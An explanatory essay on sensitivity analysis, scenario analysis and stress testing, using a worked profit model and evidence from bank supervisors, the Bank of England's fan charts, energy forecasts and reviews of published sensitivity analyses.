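# Sensitivity analysis and scenario ranges as tests of forecast robustness

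## What a sensitivity range, a scenario and a stress test are

A model's forecast depends on its inputs and on how the model combines them. Sensitivity analysis, scenario analysis and stress testing measure how strong that dependence is. In each case the analyst changes an input or part of the model, runs it again and checks how far the forecast has moved. Bank supervisors use these methods to judge whether banks could survive a recession. Government auditors look for them in the cost estimates of large public projects, and energy researchers apply them to projections that run decades ahead. The terms vary by field, and "stress test" can mean a test of a bank or a test of a formula.

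### A small profit model

Suppose a company wants to forecast next year's profit. It multiplies the number of units it expects to sell by the margin on each one, then takes off the costs that stay the same whatever it sells:

profit = volume × (price − unit cost) − fixed cost

The planners expect to sell 100,000 units at $50. Each unit costs $38 to make, and fixed costs such as rent and salaries come to $800,000. The margin is therefore $12 a unit, or $1.2 million in all, and the forecast profit is $400,000. That figure is a point estimate, a forecast given as a single number.

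Volume, price, unit cost and fixed cost are the forecast's drivers, the inputs or assumptions it depends on. A driver is material if a credible change in it could alter the decision the forecast serves. The planners regard fixed cost as settled but are unsure about the rest. They think price could be 10% above or below its base value ($45 to $55), unit cost 10% ($34.20 to $41.80) and volume 20% (80,000 to 120,000 units). For now, these ranges rest on the planners' judgment.

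The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) limits the term "model" to complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, so US bank supervisors would not count this formula as a model. The tests work the same way on the formula, though, and anyone can check the results by hand.

### What a single number leaves out

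A second company sells the same 100,000 units at the same $50. It buys its goods ready-made for $46 each and has negligible fixed costs. Its forecast profit is also $400,000 (100,000 × $4).

If sales come in 10% short, the first company's profit drops to $280,000 and the second's only to $360,000. If unit cost rises by 5%, the first company does better, making $210,000 to the second's $170,000. The $400,000 figure doesn't show that the two businesses are exposed to different risks. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, concludes in *The Need for Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis* that a point estimate alone gives no information about its uncertainty and is not enough for a good decision. Some of that uncertainty comes from not knowing the future. Some comes from bias, including managers lowering an estimate to make a programme more appealing,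 which can't be detected from the estimate alone.

A sensitivity range is the span of forecasts that results from moving a driver across its own range. How useful it is depends on the reader's decision. A lender, for example, might need the first company to earn at least $250,000. Profit stays above that amount if sales fall 10% short, but drops below it if unit cost rises 5%, so the lender knows to ask about supplier contracts before the order book. Profit falls to exactly $250,000 at a unit cost of $39.50, less than 4% above the base value. That cost is a switching value, the value of an input at which the conclusion or decision changes. GAO's *Sensitivity Analysis in Cost Estimating* describes a manager who finds the gasoline price at which one version of a programme stops being attractive, then assigns someone to watch gasoline prices.

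GAO wants the reasons for a range reported along with the range. One of its audits examined a US Air Force plan to spend almost $240 million on consolidating a military intelligence centre at RAF Croughton in the United Kingdom. GAO marked the cost estimate down on credibility because it contained no sensitivity analysis. Officials replied that the analysis was already part of the unit costs, which they had built from historical data and industry averages. An average over many past projects does carry information about what buildings usually cost, but it doesn't show which assumption about this particular building would move the total. GAO held that the estimators still had to assess the project's own risks and document where the variation came from.

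Ranges also guard against false exactness. The model risk guidance that US regulators used from 2011 until April 2026 recommends a range of outputs as a way to "avoid spurious precision" (FDIC, 2024). But a range can also mislead. The planners' price range of $45 to $55 doesn't show how likely $45 is or whether $43 can be ruled out, and any range of profits they compute from it has the same gap.

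### Uncertainty analysis and sensitivity analysis

*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes uncertainty analysis from sensitivity analysis. Uncertainty analysis estimates how uncertain a model's forecast is, given the uncertainty in its inputs. Sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs that uncertainty comes from and how strongly the forecast responds to each.

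An uncertainty analysis of the profit model would vary price, unit cost and volume over their ranges, run the formula many times and report the spread of profits. A sensitivity analysis would then work out how much of that spread comes from each driver, and might find that one driver accounts for 70% of it. The lender mostly cares about the spread. If the planners have money for one piece of market research, they need the breakdown by driver, because it shows which driver is worth estimating more precisely and which they can leave at its base value. Ideally the uncertainty analysis comes first, since an analyst has to estimate the uncertainty before apportioning it.

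In practice people mix the terms up. Saltelli and colleagues find that modellers often carry out an uncertainty analysis and call it a sensitivity analysis, and that this is close to standard usage in economics and finance. They suspect that Edward Leamer's 1985 econometrics paper, "Sensitivity analysis would help", influenced this usage. That paper is about whether a regression result survives different modelling choices. So a report described as a sensitivity analysis may contain only a high and a low figure, without explaining what drives them.

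The label also doesn't show how the analyst varied the inputs. One-at-a-time analysis changes one input and holds the others at their base values. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the uncertain inputs together over their whole ranges. The two methods can give very different results for the same model.

### Scenarios

A scenario is a set of input values, chosen to be consistent with one another, that describes one possible course of events. In a recession scenario, the company would sell fewer units and probably cut its price to keep customers. Its unit cost might also fall slightly, because suppliers short of orders would perhaps charge less. The scenario would not include record sales at a record price, even though both are within the planners' ranges.

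A person can write a scenario without believing it will happen. *Stress testing* (2026), guidelines from the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, describes an adverse scenario as a set of conditions much worse than the baseline, "severe but plausible". The result is an estimate of what profit would be if those conditions occurred.

A scenario can be too vague to test a forecast. "A recession would hurt our profits" identifies a risk but gives no amounts. A quantified scenario, such as "If volume falls by 10%, profit falls from $400,000 to $280,000", states how much the inputs change and how much the forecast changes as a result.

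### Two meanings of "stress test"

A stress test is a test under severe conditions. The term confuses people because what is tested may be an institution or a model.

The bank stress tests that make the news assess banks, not the models used to calculate the results. Finadium's *ECB stress test shows banks face €628bn losses from severe shock* reports that the European Central Bank's 2025 exercise tested 96 euro area banks against a severe hypothetical downturn. In this scenario, their combined core capital ratio fell 4 percentage points to 12.0%. The ratio compares the shareholders' capital that absorbs losses first with the banks' risk-weighted assets. The ECB concluded that the banks were resilient.

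The 2011 US guidance uses the phrase "model stress testing" in a different sense. In the FDIC text, a bank feeds its model a wide range of inputs, including extreme ones, to find where the model becomes unstable or inaccurate. A good result means that the model gives sensible answers over a known range, not that the bank has enough capital.

A single run of the profit model can test both the company and the formula. If volume falls 60%, to 40,000 units, the formula gives a loss of $320,000. We can ask whether the company has the cash to absorb that loss, and also whether the figure is believable. It may well not be. The formula is reasonable near its base values, but here it still assumes fixed costs of $800,000, when a company that had lost more than half its sales would give up premises and lay people off.

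ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, lists stress tests as a way both to measure how far a bad event would reduce reserves and to check the output of risk models. A bank that passes a stress test has shown little if the test relied on a model that nobody has tried under extreme conditions, which is why the Basel guidelines also ask banks to challenge the models behind their stress tests.

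A reverse stress test starts with a defined failure and works back to the conditions that would cause it. The company might start with the loss that would exhaust its cash, then search for combinations of price, unit cost and volume that would produce that loss. There would be many, and the useful step is judging which of them could really occur.

The ECB (2026) ran an exercise of this kind on 110 banks. It specified a fall of 300 basis points (3 percentage points) in the core capital ratio and asked each bank to design a geopolitical scenario that would cause it. In the usual EU-wide test, every bank faces the same scenario and the capital loss is the result. The banks proposed wars, sanctions, supply disruptions and cyber incidents that fitted their own weaknesses. The exercise also exposed faults in the banks' methods. At several banks, liquidity (roughly, the ability to meet payments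 as they fall due) barely changed in the scenario despite the large loss of capital, although capital and liquidity problems tend to occur together in a real crisis. The ECB will press those banks to improve their stress-testing frameworks.

### Robustness and accuracy

A forecast is robust if it changes little when its drivers vary within credible limits. Robustness is usually not evidence that a forecast is accurate, meaning that it turns out close to what happens.

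Suppose the company has forgotten a licence fee of $200,000 a year. The planners report a forecast of $400,000, but the correct figure is $200,000. The base case and every test are too high by the same amount, so the error cancels out when they are compared. A 10% drop in volume lowers the forecast by $120,000 with or without the fee. Varying price, unit cost and volume would therefore never reveal the omission. Saltelli and colleagues make the general point that an analyst can vary only some of a model's assumptions, which leaves the uncertainty in the others unexplored. Even a spreadsheet cell that always returned $400,000 would pass every sensitivity test, because no change in the assumptions would alter its result.

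Using many models and scenarios gives only limited protection against error, because modellers can share a mistake. Renewable energy is a well-documented case. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* reports that most energy-economy models have underestimated how fast renewables would spread and overestimated their costs. The solar trade publication pv magazine describes a comparison of 40 studies and 150 scenarios for clean-energy costs, in which a few studies tracked the fall in large-scale solar prices from 2020 to 2022 but none predicted the plunge that followed.

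*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares about 570 scenarios from 13 integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and climate, with its own probabilistic cost forecasts. It finds that 85% of the scenarios are above its median forecast. This is only limited evidence against the scenarios, because it compares forecasts with another forecast, and most of the scenarios still fall within the paper's 50% interval. Current data provide stronger evidence. Many of the scenarios overstate today's renewable costs, especially for solar, and several have less solar capacity in 2040 than is already running.

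Testing a forecast's accuracy requires actual outcomes, so the 2011 guidance in the FDIC text treats sensitivity analysis and back-testing as separate parts of checking a model. Back-testing compares forecasts with actual outcomes over a period that the developers did not use to build the model. For published ranges, the natural measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside them. If the company's price had landed outside its 10% band in four of the past ten years, coverage would be 60%, and the planners would have good reason to widen the band. Long-range forecasts are harder to check this way because the outcomes take years to arrive. The guidance suggests testing over shorter periods in the meantime, but does not treat this as a replacement for the long-range test.

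The opposite error is to distrust a forecast because it moves a lot. The company's profit is the small difference between $5 million of revenue and $4.6 million of costs, so a 1% change in price moves profit by $50,000, an eighth of the total. Profit is that sensitive when margins are thin, and a model that showed less movement would be wrong. Wide ranges are also often appropriate at the start of a programme, when requirements are still vague and GAO expects the range of possible costs to be widest.

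Large movements can still be a symptom of a bad model if they are unexpected. Under the 2011 guidance, "unexpectedly large changes" in output after small changes in input can indicate instability. An analyst can calculate in advance that a 1% price increase should add 50 cents on each of 100,000 units, or $50,000 in total. If the spreadsheet shows that amount, the sensitivity comes from the business, but if it shows $500,000, a formula is probably wrong.

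## Choosing which inputs to vary and how far

A driver is material if it could credibly move far enough to shift the forecast and change the decision. To estimate the possible shift, an analyst multiplies the driver's credible range by the amount the forecast changes for each unit change in the driver.

The lender in the earlier example needs the company to earn at least $250,000. The forecast is $400,000, which leaves a cushion of $150,000. Each 1% fall in volume reduces profit by $12,000, and the planners think volume could fall 20%, which would reduce profit by $240,000. Volume is therefore material. So are price, where a 10% fall costs $500,000, and unit cost, where a 10% rise costs $380,000. Fixed costs would have to rise by almost 19%, to $950,000, to use up the cushion. The planners don't expect them to move by more than 2%, or $16,000, because the lease is signed and the payroll is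 known.

The list of material inputs changes with the decision. Suppose the owner will close the business only if it will make a loss. Profit can now fall by the whole $400,000 before the decision changes. A 20% fall in volume leaves a profit of $160,000, so volume is no longer material. Neither is unit cost, though only narrowly, because a 10% rise leaves a profit of $20,000. Price stays on the list, since a 10% fall turns the profit into a loss of $100,000.

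The choice of range depends heavily on what counts as credible. The phrase "reasonably possible change" in accounting rules is hard to apply for the same reason. The analyst can save effort by starting with ranges that are deliberately too wide. The lender would still be satisfied if fixed costs rose by 15%, so the rent doesn't need research. The analyst can then spend the time on drivers that would change the decision somewhere inside the wide range. This screen can miss drivers that are harmless on their own but tend to move together. Simple multiplication is exact only when the forecast changes in proportion to the driver, as profit does here. In a model with thresholds or curves, the analyst has to test several values across the range.

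### Why ±10% on everything misleads

A common shortcut is to move every input by the same percentage. In a variation of the example, the company has a contract that fixes its price to within 1%, but its product is new, and sales could be anywhere from half to double the forecast.

| Driver | Change in profit from ±10% | Credible range | Change in profit over the credible range |
|---|---|---|---|
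| Price | ±$500,000 | ±1% | ±$50,000 |
| Unit cost | ±$380,000 | ±5% | ±$190,000 |
| Volume | ±$120,000 | half to double | −$600,000 to +$1,200,000 |
| Fixed cost | ±$80,000 | ±2% | ±$16,000 |

The uniform test puts price first and volume third. With credible ranges, volume matters far more than anything else, and price alone can't take profit below the lender's limit. A manager who relied on the uniform test might pay for research into a price that the contract has already settled. The ±10% figures are useful for comparing how strongly profit responds to equal percentage changes, but they don't show how uncertain each input is.

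The size of forecast errors can differ widely between quantities. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, measured the errors in the Annual Energy Outlook, the long-range projections of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). For petroleum consumption five years ahead, the standard deviation of the errors (a measure of their typical size) was 7%. For the oil price, it was equivalent to a factor of about 1.8, so one standard deviation either side of a $100 forecast runs from $56 to $178. If the errors followed a normal curve, which is only roughly true, a ±10% band would contain about 85% of outcomes for consumption and about 14% for the price.

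The right width also grows with the forecast horizon. Between one year out and twelve, the same figures rise from about 2% to 14% for consumption and from a factor of 1.25 to a factor of 2.7 for the price.

Kaack and colleagues considered testing another rule of thumb, a flat ±20% for forecasts five years ahead, which they believed was fairly common. They left it out because they considered the choice of 20% rather than 15% arbitrary.

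### Where a range can come from

The simplest way to set a range is to look at past variation. If the company's selling price has usually moved by less than 6% from one year to the next, the planners might use ±6%. Kaack and colleagues did something similar for energy, taking every pair of historical values a given number of years apart and measuring the spread of the changes. The method needs no record of earlier forecasts, so it is useful for a new forecaster. However, it measures how much a quantity moves, not how hard it is to predict. A price that rises 8% a year under a contract is easy to forecast, even though it varies a lot. The method would also miss the risk that a regulator might soon free a price it has held flat for ten years.

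Past forecast errors are closer to what the planners want to know. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) gives a method that needs little more than a spreadsheet. The forecaster compares earlier forecasts with the actual values, finds the absolute error that the desired share of forecasts did not exceed, then adds it to and subtracts it from the new forecast. If the planners' last ten price forecasts missed by 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 15%, eight of the ten errors were 8% or less, so an 80% range around $50 runs from $46 to $54. The paper applies the method separately to each forecast horizon, and averages neighbouring horizons where the raw errors would make the range narrower further into the future.

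Ten errors are a small sample. Everything the planners know about large misses comes from two bad years, and one more such year could shift the range noticeably. The method also assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, which can fail. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) built ranges meant to contain 80% of outcomes for GDP growth and inflation. In 2020, the pandemic year, the errors for German and US GDP fell far outside those ranges. Early forecasts for the year were much too high, while some from around the middle of the year were much too low. The ranges for US inflation mostly held.

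With more data, statistical methods can do better. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) tests one such method, split conformal calibration, on day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand. The method divides past errors into two blocks. The analyst fits a simple model of the errors to one block, then uses the other to find how wide the range must be to hold, say, 90% of them. The method's usual guarantee requires that the order of the errors doesn't matter, which isn't true of electricity forecasts because large errors tend to follow large errors. The ranges still held close to 90% of the errors over more than twelve years of data not used to design the method.

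That is good evidence for daily electricity forecasts, where a forecaster collects 365 errors a year for each hour of the day, but it is much less help to someone who forecasts annual profit. Three decades of annual forecasts gave Kaack and colleagues about 30 errors for each of their short horizons and only 19 for the twelve-year horizon. An uncertainty analysis of the model does not require a record of past errors, but the width of the forecast range it produces depends on the ranges the analyst chose for the inputs.

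A new product or a first-time project may have no relevant data, so the ranges have to come from expert judgment. Experts can account for things that past data don't reflect, such as a lost customer or a pending law, but the ranges they give are often much too narrow.

### How often the ranges held

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) provides the best-known evidence on executives. It uses 40 quarterly surveys from June 2001 to March 2011, in which senior US finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, forecast the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. Each executive also gave a low figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would be below it, and a high figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would be above it. If the executives had judged their uncertainty correctly, about 80% of returns would have fallen between the two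 figures.

Executives made 13,346 forecasts of one-year stock market returns, each with a range meant to have an 80% chance of containing the actual return. Only 36.3% of the ranges contained it. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of one-year returns in the historical record spanned 42.2 points, almost three times as much. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a range wider than that. Asking for each end of the range separately evidently didn't make the ranges wide enough.

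The thousands of answers are a smaller sample than they seem, because everyone who answered in a given quarter was forecasting the same return and the one-year periods overlap. Together they cover about a decade of market history, which included a financial crisis. The crisis can't fully explain why so many returns fell outside the ranges, because even in the calmest quarters only 59% fell inside. Only 5% to 8% of the executives surveyed replied, and they may not be typical.

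Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also tended to give narrow ranges for the returns on their own firms' projects. A company's planners may therefore not be much better at setting ranges for their own business than for share prices, which are notoriously hard to forecast. The right correction for unit cost may differ from the one for the stock market, so planners should keep their old ranges and count how many contained the actual result, rather than triple every range.

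There is some evidence that forecasters learn from outcomes that fall outside their ranges. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, followed individual finance chiefs through 14,800 forecasts over 12 years. After a return fell outside an executive's range, that executive's next ranges were wider. Overall, the ranges were far too narrow even though the central forecasts were not systematically too high or too low, so a good record on central forecasts is no reason to trust the ranges around them.

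Ranges drawn from published scenarios can miss the actual outcome even more often than executives' ranges do. The EIA publishes a reference case, its main projection, with alternative cases that assume, for example, higher oil prices or slower economic growth. Kaack and colleagues took the highest and lowest values from all the cases for each future year and checked how often the actual figure fell between them. They used 18 quantities, including fuel prices, production and consumption, from the Outlooks of 2003 to 2014 (leaving out 2009, when the EIA updated the reference case but not the alternatives). At horizons of two to nine years, the ranges contained the actual figure 13.7% of the time on average.

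The EIA never promised that its alternative cases would cover a particular share of outcomes. Each case changes only one or a few assumptions, so the cases stay closer to the reference case than they would if more assumptions changed at once. But the agency wrote in its 2017 Outlook that it "addresses the uncertainty inherent in energy projections" by developing such cases, and a reader could easily mistake their spread for a likely range. The spread also depended somewhat on how many cases the EIA published in a given year.

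Kaack and colleagues then compared the scenarios with ranges built from past errors. They fitted a normal curve to the errors known at the time, centred it on the reference case, and scored it on later outcomes. A forecast scores well if it puts most of its probability close to the outcome, so a forecaster can't score well just by making the range very wide. The error-based curve beat the scenarios for all 18 quantities, by a statistically significant margin. It was the best of four data-based methods for nine of the quantities, and the method based on past variation was best for three.

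These results rest on only five to eleven Outlooks for each horizon, and neighbouring Outlooks tend to have similar errors. The normal curve may also understate the chance of extreme errors, which are common in energy forecasting. Past errors predicted the size of future errors but were a poor guide to their direction. When Kaack and colleagues shifted the central forecast to correct for its past bias, it got worse for 16 of the 18 quantities. An analyst who copies the method should usually leave the central forecast unchanged and adjust only the width of the range around it.

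### Fan charts or scenarios

Central banks have publicly argued over the same choice. A fan chart shows a central forecast inside shaded bands that widen over time, each with a stated probability of containing the outcome. The Bank of England pioneered these charts about three decades ago. In 2023, after large forecast errors during the pandemic and the energy crisis, it asked former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke to review its forecasting. He recommended abolishing the charts.

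Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, called the use of past errors a "defensible first step" but mainly criticised the adjustments that followed. The Bank started with its errors since 2004. Its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, could then widen or narrow the fan and tilt it up or down to reflect the risks it saw. Bernanke found little data or quantitative analysis behind these adjustments and concluded that they gave a false sense of precision. The fans for different variables were also not properly connected. A greater risk of high inflation should affect the fans for growth and unemployment too, but working that out would have taken hundreds of simulations. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed thought the charts communicated little, and the public paid little attention to them.

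He wanted the Bank to publish selected scenarios beside its central forecast. A scenario can show how a specific risk, such as a jump in energy prices, would affect inflation and unemployment, and how the Bank might respond. The committee would choose the scenarios most relevant to the decision at hand. To convey the overall uncertainty, he suggested publishing the actual distribution of the Bank's past errors and a discussion of their causes.

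The case for keeping probability ranges is that scenarios normally come without probabilities. A pension fund that reads about 5.5% inflation in an adverse scenario needs some idea of the odds to decide how much to spend on protection against it. The energy results also suggest that readers who treat the gap between two scenarios as a likely range will be badly misled. Kaack and colleagues recommend publishing both scenarios and probability ranges, since scenarios help users understand the assumptions behind a forecast. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) likewise favours using several forecasts and communicating the uncertainty around the central one.

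The Bank's inflation fans have also performed better than the criticism might suggest. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) found them relatively well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fell in the bands about as often as they should. The growth fans were less well calibrated. Quantile regressions, which estimate the high and low ends of the range directly from current conditions such as the state of credit markets, did better than the fans in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes. These results support Bernanke's doubts about how the Bank made its fans more than they support his recommendation to drop them.

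At the time of Bernanke's review, the ECB's staff, like the Bank of England, based their forecast on the path of interest rates implied by financial markets. The Federal Reserve published the "dot plot", which shows anonymously where each of its policymakers thinks rates should go over the next few years. The spread of the dots measures how much the policymakers disagree. It is not a forecast range, because they could all agree and still be wrong.

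The Bank of England now publishes scenarios alongside its fan charts. Its November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) has a central projection and two scenarios. In the adverse scenario, oil costs about 30% more than in the central projection, gas costs a little over 50% more, and the rise in energy prices feeds more strongly into wages and other prices. Inflation at the end of 2027 is then 5.5%, compared with 4.0% in the central projection. In the second scenario, demand is weaker and inflation is 3.6%. All three figures assume the same path for interest rates, although the Bank would probably set a different path if either scenario came true.

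The fan charts in the same report are based only on past forecast errors, and the committee no longer tilts them to show where it thinks the risks lie. This removes much of the judgment that Bernanke criticised. The Bank designs the fans to contain the outcome 90 times out of 100, but it leaves out errors from the pandemic because it considers that period exceptional. The 90% figure is therefore too high for a reader who wants to allow for another shock on that scale.

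## Changing one input at a time

One-at-a-time analysis is the simplest way to use the planners' ranges. It starts from a base case, here the forecast profit of $400,000. The analyst moves one input to the low end of its range, runs the model and records the output, then does the same at the high end. The analyst returns that input to its base value before changing the next one. The profit model has four drivers, so this takes nine runs, two for each driver and one for the base case. The analyst then ranks the drivers by swing, the difference between each driver's two results.

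| Driver | Range | Profit at the bad end | Profit at the good end | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | ±10% | −$100,000 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Unit cost | ±10% | $20,000 | $780,000 | $760,000 |
| Volume | ±20% | $160,000 | $640,000 | $480,000 |
| Fixed cost | ±2% | $384,000 | $416,000 | $32,000 |

A tornado chart plots these results as horizontal bars across a vertical line at the base forecast. The bars run from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom, which gives the chart its funnel shape. Price has the longest bar here and the only one that extends into losses.

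Tornado charts are common in medicine. *Model parameters influencing the cost-effectiveness of sacubitril/valsartan in heart failure* covers 37 models with sensitivity analyses, of which 33 changed inputs one at a time and 24 included a tornado chart. The length of each bar depends partly on the range chosen for that input. Seventeen models took their ranges from 95% confidence intervals where they could. Others used ranges the modellers thought plausible, or blanket changes of ±5% to ±50%.

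A tornado chart also uses only two points for each input, so it can miss what happens between them. Suppose the factory can make 105,000 units with its present staff and needs a second shift, costing $240,000 a year, to make more. Profit rises to $460,000 at 105,000 units, drops to about $220,000 just beyond that, and is back at $400,000 by 120,000 units. On the chart, extra sales would appear to make no difference to profit.

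A spider chart could show the drop because it plots the output against percentage changes in each input, at as many points as the analyst likes. In *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) criticize the chart because every input has to move by the same percentages, which they say is rarely realistic.

### Elasticity and switching values

Elasticity is the percentage change in the output for a 1% change in an input. A 1% rise in price raises profit by 12.5%, so the elasticity of profit with respect to price is 12.5. Elasticity depends on the base case but not on the planners' ranges. If volume were 80,000, profit would be $160,000 and a 1% price rise would add $40,000, or 25%, so the elasticity would double to 25 even though the price was the same.

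Switching values are often more useful to someone making a decision. If the owner will close the business rather than run it at a loss, the switching value of each driver is the value at which profit reaches zero.

| Driver | Elasticity | Value at which profit is zero | Change from base | Planners' range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 12.5 | $46 | −8% | ±10% |
| Unit cost | −9.5 | $42 | +10.5% | ±10% |
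| Volume | 3 | about 66,667 units | −33% | ±20% |
| Fixed cost | −2 | $1,200,000 | +50% | ±2% |

Only the switching value for price is inside the planners' range. The switching value for unit cost is $42, 20 cents above the top of its range, $41.80. Since people tend to set ranges too narrow, that margin offers the owner little reassurance. A tornado chart would show a small profit at the high-cost end of the unit cost bar, and a reader could easily conclude that unit cost is safe. The switching value shows how narrow the margin is, and it stays at $42 if someone later widens the range.

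Health economists call this a threshold analysis, and few of them report one. *Health economic evaluation of health promotion and disease prevention in Germany* found threshold analyses in 7.7% of the 117 models that had any sensitivity analysis, while 87.2% had one-at-a-time tests. A threshold analysis usually needs only a few more runs of the same model.

### The geometric argument

The best-known objection to the method is geometric and comes from Saltelli and Annoni's *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). If every input is rescaled so that its range is one unit wide, with the base value in the middle, two inputs form a square in which each point is one combination of values. Three inputs form a cube, and more than three form a hypercube, which follows the same rules.

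One-at-a-time analysis starts at the centre of the cube and moves half a unit in each direction, to the middle of each face. It never reaches a corner, where several inputs are at their extremes together. All the tested points lie on or inside a sphere that just touches the faces. For k inputs, the share of the cube that the sphere fills is

share = π^(k/2) / (Γ(k/2 + 1) × 2^k)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. With ten inputs, Γ(6) is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, and the share is π^5 / (120 × 1,024), or about 0.25%. With two inputs it is 79%, and with three it is 52%.

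The share falls this fast because adding inputs moves the corners farther from the centre, while the faces stay at the same distance. In ten dimensions, a corner is more than three times as far from the centre as the middle of a face, and there are 1,024 corners. *Socio-environmental modeling shows physics-like confidence* (Puy, Bacon and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to two global water models. The share is 2 × 10^−14 for WaterGAP, which has 30 parameters, and about 4 × 10^−24 for PCR-GLOBWB, which has 44.

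Even these figures overstate how much of the input space the method covers, because the tested points lie only on straight lines through the sphere's centre and don't fill the sphere. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), which analyses a model of lithium-ion batteries, calls the 0.25% "a very generous upper bound estimate" for that reason.

The percentages make the argument look stronger than it is, though. A line has no volume, but neither does any finite set of points, including 10,000 random ones. Random points do better because some of them fall far from the centre lines, where the effects of joint changes show up. The information lost by staying on the lines depends on the model. If the output is a sum of separate effects, each proportional to its input, a few runs determine it everywhere in the cube, including the unexplored 99.75%.

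In the profit model, the effects of price and unit cost add up when volume is fixed. A price of $45 and a unit cost of $41.80 together reduce profit by $880,000, the sum of their separate effects, leaving a loss of $480,000. None of the nine runs produced a loss close to that size, but a reader could calculate it from the table.

Price and volume are different because the formula multiplies them. Cutting the price by $1 costs the company $100,000 at the base volume, but only $80,000 if volume has already fallen to 80,000 units. Adding the separate effects of a $45 price and a volume of 80,000 units gives a loss of $340,000, but changing both in the formula gives a loss of $240,000. An effect of changing inputs together that differs from the sum of their separate effects is called an interaction.

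Some of the unexplored space may also not be worth exploring, although the cube gives every combination of inputs equal weight. *Eight quick tips for data-model integration in ecology* recommends global methods for finding interactions but warns that a random draw of all the inputs can describe a system that couldn't exist.

### When both inputs appear not to matter

A simple formula shows how badly the method can fail:

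Y = X1 × X2

Both inputs range from −1 to 1, with base values of zero. Moving X1 to 1 gives Y = 1 × 0 = 0, and moving it to −1 also gives zero. The same happens with X2. The tornado chart therefore has no bars, and an analyst who trusted it would conclude that neither input affects the output, even though Y is 1 or −1 whenever both inputs are at the ends of their ranges.

Suppose a company forecasts that it will hold no foreign currency and that the exchange rate will stay the same. Its currency gain or loss is the amount it holds multiplied by the change in the rate. It therefore loses nothing if it ends up holding €1 million but the rate doesn't move, or if the euro falls 10% but it holds none. If it holds €1 million and the euro falls 10%, it loses a tenth of the value of its euros. A test that changed only one input at a time would show no currency risk.

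The formula is an extreme case because both base values are zero. If both were 1, changing either input would change Y. In the profit model, the margin and the volume are both well above zero, so one-at-a-time analysis detects them and gets only their combined effect wrong. The risk of missing an input is greatest when the base case sets it to zero or switches it off, as with a penalty clause that applies only after a delay.

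Varying two inputs together over a grid of values would reveal an interaction, but only between the two the analyst chooses. Ten inputs make 45 pairs, and testing all of them would still miss effects that appear only when three inputs change together. Variance-based indices divide the output's variance among the inputs and their interactions, so the analyst doesn't have to guess in advance which inputs interact.

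### How many published analyses rely on it

Saltelli and colleagues report that 42% of the highly cited papers in their 2019 review "fail the elementary requirement to properly explore the space of the input factors". They searched Scopus for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty in the title, abstract or keywords, and found about 6,000. They then took the 20 most cited in each of 19 subject areas, reasoning that these set the standard for their fields. Many papers appeared in more than one list. The team read 324 and discarded 44, mostly because they contained no real sensitivity or uncertainty analysis, which left 280.

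Papers failed if they changed inputs only one at a time, whether by finite steps or by calculating derivatives, and passed if they changed inputs together, even if they then only inspected scatter plots. The review's main results table gives a different split, with 34% one-at-a-time, 41% global, and 25% unclear or without a sensitivity analysis. The 42% figure seems to leave out the unclear cases, since an earlier draft by Saltelli and colleagues divides the analyses into 42% one-at-a-time and 58% global, with no third group.

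Changing one input at a time is adequate for a linear model, so neither figure is quite the share of papers that got something wrong. The draft also counts 57 papers, or 20% of the 280, that used the method on a model the reviewers could tell was nonlinear. In another 125 papers the method or the form of the model was unclear, and treating all of those as failures raises the share to 65%. The 20% is the safest number to quote, but the true share is probably higher, since the reviewers could confirm that a model was linear in only 7% or 8% of cases.

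The choice of method varied a lot by field. In engineering, global analyses outnumbered one-at-a-time ones by 38 to 16. One-at-a-time analyses were more common in economics and finance, by 8 to 5, and in business, management and accounting, by 7 to 4, though these are tiny samples.

*Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), a short article by Saltelli in UABDivulga, gives a much worse estimate for an earlier year: 96% of analyses fell short in 2014. That figure came from searching for the names of global techniques, which misses papers that use a simple global method without naming it. The 2019 team read the papers, but only highly cited ones, which ought to be better than average.

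Later surveys mostly find that the habit has persisted:

- **Life cycle assessment.** Lo Piano and Benini (2022), in *A critical perspective on uncertainty appraisal and sensitivity analysis*, reviewed 344 articles on the environmental impact of products. Almost 190 changed one input at a time, just over 20 used global methods and 8 used both.
- **All fields.** Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024), in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis*, searched 16,513 documents and found that global methods accounted for roughly a fifth. This was another keyword search, so it probably undercounts them.
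- **Water models.** Puy and colleagues read 978 papers that mentioned uncertainty or sensitivity. Only 30% contained a technical sensitivity analysis, and those that tested the model's output mostly did it one input at a time.
- **Real options.** This field values the freedom to delay, expand or abandon an investment. Kozlova and Yeomans found one-at-a-time tests in 66% of 131 papers, two-at-a-time tests in 22%, and global methods in just four papers.

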